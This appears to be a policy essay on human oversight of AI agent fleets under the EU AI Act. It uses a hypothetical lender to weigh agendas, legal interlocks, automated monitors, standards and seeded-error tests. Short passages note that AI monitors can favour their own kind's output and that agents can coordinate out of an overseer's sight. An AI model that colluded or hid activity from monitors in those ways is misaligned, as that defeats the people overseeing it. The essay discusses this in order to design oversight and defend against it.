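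The idea draws on Thomas Sheridan's research on supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts. Baum and colleagues therefore emphasize the supervisor's work before and after the agent acts.

The cycle begins with specification. The supervisor writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a case back to her. She can test a draft on a simulated agent first. At runtime the agent follows the specification, and outside controls such as tripwires alert her when a case meets one of her conditions. During inspection she compares the agent's behavior over many actions with what she wanted, and revises the specification for the next round.

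In one example, an agent handles email for the head of a research group. Each meeting it declines seems reasonable to decline, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group had never written down that supervising students matters more than talking to journalists, because she took it for granted. When she sees the pattern, she notices the gap and adds the priority.

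By then the students have already missed a week of meetings. Inspection finds this kind of error after it has done some harm, so it works better for mistakes that a firm can correct than for a refusal that causes somebody to lose a house.

The method also requires technology that stores each rule in the agenda with the reasons behind it, keeps records a person can read, and applies revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues suspect that current agents don't meet these requirements, and they would postpone high-risk uses until agents do. They also concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. Their account is philosophical, and they haven't tested whether supervisors who write agendas prevent more harm.

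### How the cycle fits Article 14

Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14 and match it to four of the five abilities in paragraph 4.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What would provide it | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Records that a person can compare with the agenda | Somebody still needs time to read them |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | No match offered | A supervisor who sees good results every week may start to skim |
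| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An agenda that states reasons | An agent that misreads a payslip will give reasons that fit the misreading |
| (d) Override the system or decide not to use it | Quick revisions, and conditions that return a case to a person | A case that meets no condition never reaches her |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | The same, with controls outside the agent | Somebody has to notice that a stop is necessary |

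The agenda matches the override requirement least well, because a person must be able to override an agent in any situation, and the agenda returns to a person only the situations that somebody foresaw. A lender that relied on it would still need to check a random sample of the other files. The agenda also does not address automation bias, which matters because a person can over-trust an agent as easily during a weekly inspection as in an approval queue.

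Whether this counts as oversight depends largely on how often the supervisor repeats the cycle. Article 14 covers the period of use, so a rule that someone writes once, before launch, is closer to design than to oversight. If the head of credit revised the agenda once a year, the lender's agents would process nearly a million files between revisions, which would be hard to call supervision. Weekly revisions, with a person answering escalations in between, would fit the term much better.

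It is also unsettled who owes the duty. Article 14 binds the provider, but Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer writes the agenda. They suggest that writing it could fall under Article 26, while the provider has to build agents that can follow an agenda. Providers might also supply a default agenda.

Article 25 complicates this, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. A lender's lawyer might therefore advise leaving the provider's defaults alone, even if they are a poor fit for the lender's customers. The Commission could remove that worry in its guidelines.

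Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility assumes one human principal and excludes deployments where the principal is an institution or several people share the role. At the lender, the head of credit would probably write the agenda and the supervisor would answer the escalations. Part of the account still applies. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the agenda must explain and justify it when harm occurs, even if she did nothing wrong, and that she is to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The head of credit, who chose the terms, would therefore have to answer first.

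### Autonomy Under Law

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more mechanical version, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A register ties each agent to a legally responsible person, who approves a mandate written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. Software called a legal interlock checks each action the mandate covers before the agent takes it. The interlock then allows the action, denies it, forwards it to a central system or escalates it to a person, who spends time only on escalated actions.

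The paper compares the head of credit with an investor who sets the prices at which her shares should be bought and sold. The investor is fairly held responsible for a trade within those limits, even though she wasn't watching when it happened. This is a good argument about who should answer for an action, but a weaker one about oversight, because the investor has decided nearly everything that matters about the trade, while a head of credit who limits debt relative to income has decided much less about an applicant who will pay off her car loan next month.

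The comparison doesn't help with data protection law either. Writing the lending policy probably doesn't count as taking part in an individual refusal, so a refusal that software issues under a policy written last year probably still counts as solely automated, no matter who signed it.

Coded rules also leave gaps. In the paper's example, an agent running an online business could stay under its spending limit and deal only with approved partners while misleading customers about prices. To catch this, an AI model would compare the agent's actions with a standard in plain language, and the software would escalate any action that passed the coded rules but appeared to breach the standard.

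The paper acknowledges that escalation can fail because reviewers tire and begin to approve by reflex. To address this, it proposes taking control of escalation away from the agents. The interlock issues each escalation, so an agent can't suppress one, and after an approval the software carries out exactly the action the person saw. The mandate also limits the combined rate of escalations from a group of agents. If the group exceeds that limit, the software narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver.

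That limit is the most useful part of the proposal, because software would enforce the kind of maximum load per reviewer that Reid and colleagues recommend. At the lender, the software could stop agents from taking new files once 16 refusals were waiting for review.

None of this ensures that the reviewer reads what she approves. The paper acknowledges that the architecture does not control the quality of her judgement, and that it records a careless approval under her name but does not prevent it. A supervisor with too little time is still in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over, and the records make it easier to blame her.

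Another feature could turn nominal review into a standing permission. The paper predicts that a learning component will study the person's past decisions. If she consistently approves a type of action, the component can propose a change to the mandate, and once she accepts it, such actions no longer reach her. This makes sense if she read the earlier cases, but she could also accept the change with one click after approving 500 refusals in six seconds each.

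The paper lists other limits. Poor drafting can do more harm than good, and a contract between two firms may not cover harm to outsiders. Unregistered agents can still operate elsewhere. The claims that the architecture prevents certain failures are claims about its design, and they still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. Simulations comparing harm with and without the system are under way, but no results have been reported yet.

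### Permissions and partial holds

Some limits require no judgement about the merits of a case. A lender could tell its agents never to email bank statements outside the firm, but that relies on the language model following the instruction. If the email software rejects outside addresses, the limit holds even when the model makes a mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies minimising privileges through controls outside the model as a specific compliance challenge for agents.

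NVIDIA's OpenShell is a commercial example. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it runs each agent in an isolated environment and gives it placeholders instead of real passwords and keys. If the agent sends a placeholder to an unapproved destination, the recipient doesn't get the real password or key.

The lender could apply the same principle to refusals by letting agents propose them but allowing only separate software to send the letter. This would prevent any refusal from going out without a release, but it wouldn't show whether a particular refusal was right.

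While a step awaits the supervisor's approval, the software can hold only the steps that depend on it and let other work on the file continue. Suppose an agent proposes a refusal because the applicant's income seems too low. The refusal letter and the entry in the lender's records have to wait, but the agent can still request a missing payslip or check the property's value. If the supervisor rejects the proposal, the file is further along than if all work had stopped. Because waiting delays the file less, she is under less pressure to approve quickly.

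Partial holds work only if somebody knows which steps depend on which, and agents often change their plans as they go. For example, cancelling an applicant's reserved interest rate makes sense only if the lender is going to refuse her, though it may look like routine tidying. If the software lets that step through, part of the refusal takes effect before anyone approves it. A safer default is to hold every step that affects the applicant or anyone outside the firm, unless a person has cleared that type of step in advance. Partial holds also leave the number of reviews unchanged.

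### Monitors that read everything

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads the agents' activity and flags a small share of it for the supervisor to review. The main argument for monitors is that they can read more than a person can. If one file in 200 is wrong, a supervisor who reads 133 randomly chosen files will on average find fewer than one of the day's 19 wrong files. Suppose a monitor reads all 3,840 files and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the others. It sends her 92 files, of which 15 are wrong. At three minutes each, she can read them all in under five hours.

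These rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the monitor flags 5% of the files that are sound, she gets 206 files a day and needs more than ten hours to read them. Even at 2%, five out of six flags are false alarms, so she may learn to dismiss flags.

The more serious objection is that a monitor built from an AI model can have the same weaknesses as the agents it monitors. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes this point, citing Panickssery and colleagues, who found that a language model acting as a judge scores its own output higher than other models' output, and Motwani and colleagues, who showed that agents can coordinate in ways hidden from an overseer.

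Most of the gain could be lost if the monitor makes the same errors as the agents. Suppose 15 of the day's 19 wrong files come from one misreading of overseas payslips, and the monitor misreads the payslips too and flags only 10% of those 15 files. It would then find about five of the 19 wrong files, and its report would look the same as on a day with few errors.

Adding checks helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. Three checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if they were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same errors. A lender should therefore use a different model for the monitor and combine it with simple fixed rules, such as comparing the income on the payslip with the deposits in the bank account.

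Critics also point out that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. This is true of a monitor that checks a file after the refusal letter has gone, but less true of one that can hold the letter. *Law at the Speed of AI* would let its learning component restrict an agent or call in a person, but never expand the agent's authority, so a faulty monitor could miss a bad action but couldn't authorise a forbidden one. In the example with 92 flags, however, holding the letters would make 76 or 77 applicants with sound files wait for no reason, although not for long if the supervisor was at her desk.

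A monitor can extend a person's oversight, but it can't take her place under Article 14 because it isn't a natural person. She has to decide what it checks for, read the files it flags, and check some of the files it passes. Checking passed files is easy to neglect because she will nearly always find nothing wrong. After reading the day's 92 flagged files, she has time to check about 41 others. If the monitor misses four wrong files a day, she would need around 70 working days for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

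### Green's case for institutional oversight

In all these designs, the decision to use agents comes before the question of how to supervise them. Ben Green questioned that order in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when somebody objects to the algorithm.

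Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it in the decision at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. These justifications would then have to be open to public review, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The proposal would require the lender to show beforehand that its supervisor could catch errors across 40 agents, whereas under Article 26 of the AI Act a regulator has to show that she lacked the necessary support. The lender could do this by running the agents on old applications, without affecting anyone, and measuring what she and the monitor missed. The same test would apply to an agenda or a set of coded rules.

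Green wrote about government, and a private lender has no obvious democratic process for reviewing the evidence. A financial regulator could review it instead, though it might lack the staff to do so for every firm. The review could also hold agents to a standard that the existing process has never met. If the lender's human credit officers wrongly refuse one applicant in 50, blocking a better system because its oversight is imperfect would leave applicants worse off. The evidence should therefore compare the whole system, including its human oversight, with the process it replaces. With that change, Green's proposal is stronger than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because a firm can fail the review before anyone is harmed.

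### Singapore's combination

IMDA's national framework for Singapore combines limits on agents, logs and human accountability. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) lists its four steps: firms should assess the risks and limit what agents can do, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and support responsible use through transparency and training.

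IMDA reserves human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. To guard against automation bias, it also wants firms to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works. These audits are valuable because a reviewer's attention can decline, which a simple approval rule doesn't account for.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with financial firms. The framework covers what an agent may do, how the firm assesses a proposed action before it happens, and which records the firm keeps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). SAFR also provides for human review before some actions take effect. Fintech News Singapore lists approving credit applications as a possible use of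 such agents, so the framework is relevant to a lender.

According to A-Team Insight, SAFR's checkpoints keep agents within limits that the financial institution sets. Nobody outside the firm has to agree that those limits are good, so a lender with a poor credit policy could follow the framework closely and enforce that policy on every applicant. SAFR gives firms a sensible order of work, but it is voluntary. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit to making it mandatory.

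### Which refusals the lender can settle in advance

A rule can decide a refusal when the lender's policy leaves no discretion and software can verify the relevant fact, but a person needs to decide refusals that depend on interpreting someone's circumstances.

| Ground for refusal | Can a rule settle it? | When a person is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant is under 18 | Yes, using a verified date of birth | If the applicant disputes the date |
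| The loan exceeds the lender's maximum | Yes | If the applicant contests the refusal |
| Income is too low, based on standard payslips | Partly, because the arithmetic is fixed but the agent may have misread the figure | If the result is close to the limit or another check gives a different figure |
| Income is irregular or comes from overseas, or the applicant has explained missed payments | No | Always, before the refusal goes out |

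The software has to check for itself whether a refusal falls under a fixed rule. If it relies on the agent's classification, difficult cases that the agent misclassifies will bypass the reviewer. The lender also needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for refusals that no person sees, and someone to handle those refusals when applicants object.

The savings depend on how many refusals are simple enough for fixed rules to settle. The rules would have to settle two-thirds of the lender's 48 refusals an hour for one person to be able to read the rest, and she would then have no time for the monitor's 11 or 12 flags an hour. The lender would therefore need two people for its 40 agents. If the rules settled that two-thirds, one person could supervise about 24 agents, compared with 13 if she had to read every refusal.

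## How to test whether oversight works

The estimate that two people could supervise the lender's 40 agents assumes that a reviewer will spot a wrongful refusal in three minutes. The lender can test this by measuring how many of these refusals its reviewers catch. EU law doesn't yet specify how to measure this or what result would be good enough.

### What effective oversight would change

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways a person can do this, from least to most demanding. She can take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. She can identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. She can also work with the system to get better results than either would alone, which requires her to leave good outputs as they are.

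The lender's supervisor could answer every escalation promptly and still miss most of the wrongful refusals. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on an interdisciplinary seminar, suggests comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. The lender could have independent credit officers judge 1,000 proposed refusals without seeing the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose they find that 20 proposals were wrong and that the reviewers corrected 15 of them, but also turned six sound refusals into loans the applicants can't afford. Review has then reduced the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 11, a net reduction of nine rather than 15.

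At ten minutes per file and €40 an hour, this exercise would cost about €6,700. A lender would probably do it once or twice a year and rely on cheaper tests in between.

### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing technical standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. The one on human oversight is a draft called prEN 18229-3. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once a standard is published, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator must assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless it has evidence to the contrary.

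This presumption helps the software company that sells the lender its agents. The Act lets providers of credit systems assess their own conformity, so no outside body tests the oversight design before launch. The presumption helps the lender less, because it covers requirements for systems, such as Article 14, and not the deployer's duties in Article 26. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

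The German standards body published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Approval isn't automatic, since a related draft on quality management failed to win enough support in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC still adopted that standard on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026), so a failed vote can delay a standard by some months.

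To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some delayed drafts may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held for the next version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that six drafts are eligible for this direct publication. If the oversight draft is published this way, a comment that it neglects large fleets of agents could not change the first edition.

DIN publishes the table of contents for free and sells the full draft from €105.20. The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not how strict its requirements are. Several subjects are relevant to a supervisor with many agents. The right-hand column below lists questions the lender would want answered, not summaries of the clauses.

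| Heading in the draft | Question for a lender with 40 agents |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction timeframe | How soon after a faulty update must somebody be able to halt the agents? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What must replace live intervention when the agents act too fast for it? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when more refusals arrive than the reviewers can read? |
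| Review of oversight assignments | Who reconsiders the staffing when the fleet grows to 100 agents? |
| Testing for automation bias | Do reviewers still catch errors after weeks of sound proposals? |

The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. At the lender, these could mean reviewing a sample of closed files, intervening when the monitor flags a case, and having a supervisor watch the refusal rate.

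The part on testing for automation bias and the part on overload each take up less than a page. Neither is likely to contain a detailed test method or a staffing formula. The part on biometric identification takes up about two pages.

Little commentary on the clauses has been published, partly because the drafts were confidential until their public enquiries. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded before the August draft that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Older guides can also mislead readers because they place human oversight in Part 1 of the framework. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 1 as just "Logging".

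A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight to every type of organisation. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* lists it as in the final stages of production. The standard's public summary doesn't mention workload or how many systems one person oversees. Such guidance doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### Checklists and experiments

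In their 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test for compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment in the place where people oversee the system.

A checklist is quick and familiar to auditors. The paper's sample items include whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The lender's supervisor could meet all three while spending six seconds on each file. More detailed items would help, but the possible requirements are endless, and it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

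In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, or to the same workplace after its software or staff change. Langer and colleagues worry particularly about the burden on small businesses.

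They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. The lender wouldn't face an experiment under that rule, because its checklist result would be clear and favourable. Workload would be a better trigger, so a regulator could require an experiment whenever reviewers have less time per file than the firm says a proper review takes.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has moved towards a more demanding checklist. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) disputes the assumption that operators will catch whatever goes wrong, and says human judgement helps in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react. It cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists of all experience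 levels.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further on workload, with a maximum quota for each operator's shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes decisions. It leaves the size of the quota to the organisation and doesn't mention how many systems one operator may supervise. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but a private lender could use most of it.

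The guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI authority, describes a simple experiment for testing oversight, although it too sets no limit on workload or systems per person. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records how its staff respond. In one example, the system proposes an amount of public aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

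### Four measures

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose a lender's three reviewers together read all 48 refusals an hour, or 384 a day, and the lender adds eight wrongful refusals each day. After about eight working days, it has planted 60 and the reviewers have caught 45, or 75%. Reading the 60 planted files at three minutes each takes three hours of staff time.

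With only 60 seeded errors, luck affects the result considerably. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range for the true catch rate, where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted:

95% interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 45 out of 60, the range is about 63% to 84%. If the lender planted 240 errors and its reviewers caught 180, the range would narrow to 69% to 80%. For one reviewer who caught 15 out of 20, the range would be 53% to 89%, far too wide to justify disciplining her.

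The catch rate also lets the lender estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they correctly overturned 12 real refusals over the same eight days, and they catch 75% of errors, there were probably about 16 wrongful refusals, and they missed about four. Across the catch rate's whole interval, the estimate of missed errors ranges from two to seven. The lender couldn't make this estimate from the override rate alone. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

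The lender should also check overrides, because a reviewer who sent back every refusal would catch every seeded error without separating sound refusals from wrong ones. A second credit officer should judge a sample of overridden files without knowing the first verdict. Suppose one reviewer catches 75% of errors and wrongly queries 2% of sound refusals, while another catches 90% but wrongly queries 30%. In a day's 384 refusals, the first would wrongly query about eight and the second about 115. The second reviewer's higher catch rate hardly makes up for the extra queries.

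Time per review is easy to get from the logs but hard to interpret, partly because reviewers can leave files open. Comparing times for caught and missed errors can also mislead, because a reviewer who finds an error spends extra time recording it. Review time is most useful as a warning. If the median falls from three minutes to one after the lender adds agents, the lender should repeat the seeded-error test.

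Finally, the lender can measure how long it takes to stop the fleet. In a drill, somebody simulates a fault without warning the supervisor and records the time until the last agent halts safely. Suppose she notices the alarm after two minutes, waits six for her manager's permission, and the agents take one more to halt. In those nine minutes the fleet would close 72 files. If she could stop it without permission, it would close only 24, so the permission rule is the main problem. The lender should run the drill on a copy of the system, since halting the real fleet would delay applicants.

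### Raising the load until performance drops

A catch rate of 75% applies only to the workload at which the lender measured it. To find out how many reviewers it needs, the lender can repeat the test at several speeds. The same people should work at every speed, with the speeds in random order and similar errors at each, so that practice or tiredness doesn't distort the comparison. The fastest rounds should use old applications, because current applicants shouldn't suffer from a review the lender expects to be poor.

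The results below are invented. The last column assumes the agents wrongly propose one refusal in 200, or 480 in a year of 250 working days.

| Reviewers sharing 48 refusals an hour | Refusals per reviewer per hour | Seeded errors caught out of 60 | Catch rate and 95% interval | Wrongful refusals sent out per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 80% (68% to 88%) | 96 |
| 3 | 16 | 45 | 75% (63% to 84%) | 120 |
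| 2 | 24 | 33 | 55% (42% to 67%) | 216 |
| 1 | 48 | 15 | 25% (16% to 37%) | 360 |

Performance drops somewhere between 16 and 24 refusals an hour. The intervals for those two speeds overlap slightly, but the drop is probably real, because a direct comparison gives a range of 3 to 37 percentage points. The difference between 8 and 16 an hour could easily be chance. A lender with these results couldn't justify a limit above 16 an hour, but it would have a good case for one if its reviewers still caught 75% at 24.

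Any threshold for "sufficient" oversight needs a normative judgement, as the legal working group at Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' seminar concluded. The table can't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, but it makes the trade-offs explicit. Dropping from three reviewers to two would save €80,000 a year and let through 96 more wrongful refusals. That saves about €830 for each extra applicant wronged, which would be hard to defend to a regulator. Doubling the team from three to six would cost €240,000 and prevent perhaps 24 wrongful refusals, or €10,000 each. The lender might do better to spend that money on fixing the agents.

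A realistic test should also include interruptions. Another group at the seminar considered a remote overseer of self-driving vehicles, whose workload fluctuates and who has to drop other work whenever a vehicle escalates a problem. If the lender's reviewers also answer alarms, a test with an uninterrupted queue of refusals will overstate how much they catch on an ordinary day.

### Why the results may look too good

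People tend to take more care when they know they are being tested. This is hard to avoid in a separate test environment, which AESIA recommends, because staff know that no applicant is waiting. The lender would get a more realistic result by telling staff that it sometimes plants errors, but not when. The EDPS checklist supports planting anomalies regularly, provided they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. To meet that condition, the lender could invent the applicants and have the software block all letters generated from the planted files. It would also need someone to answer calls to these applicants, because a diligent reviewer may phone them.

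Planting errors gives reviewers more reason to look for them, because errors become more common. If one refusal in 200 is wrong and the lender adds another eight wrong refusals a day, reviewers see about five times as many errors as before. A lender that plants errors for only two weeks a year will therefore overestimate its catch rate for the other 50. If it plants them all year, the extra alertness becomes part of normal work and the measured catch rate reflects it. EDPS lists planted anomalies among its "vigilance aids".

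Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files, or warn one another about them, especially if they could lose their jobs over a miss. The checklist recommends analysing the causes of failures instead of scapegoating. For the lender, that means using the results to assess the workload, the screen and the training before judging any reviewer.

Rare harms are harder to test for, because somebody has to imagine an error before planting it. A misread payslip is easy to create, but unfair treatment of one group may show only across hundreds of files. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that definitions of fairness conflict, so there may be no agreed answer to score a reviewer against. Planted files also can't reproduce a failure like the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents never sent anything for approval.

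The lender can reduce this problem by basing its planted errors on complaints, successful appeals and mistakes that the second credit officer finds. It should also report results by type of error. Reviewers who catch 45 out of 60 errors might have found all 30 arithmetic errors but only 15 of the 30 that required knowledge of an applicant's circumstances. The 75% average would not show that they missed half of the errors for which a person is most needed. For system-wide failures, a drill is a better test than a planted file.

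Firms also have an incentive to test on quiet days, with their best reviewers and obvious errors. An outsider should therefore choose the dates and at least some of the planted files. EDPS lists an independent third-party audit that covers the operators' role as well as the software. If the lender is a regulated financial institution, the national financial supervisor will normally enforce the AI Act for its credit systems, and could appoint such an auditor or review the auditor's work. The lender should have to record the workload when each planted file arrived, who reviewed the file and how long that person had been on shift. The auditor could then separate the results for the busiest tenth of hours from the rest, and check whether the lender had run any tests during those hours.
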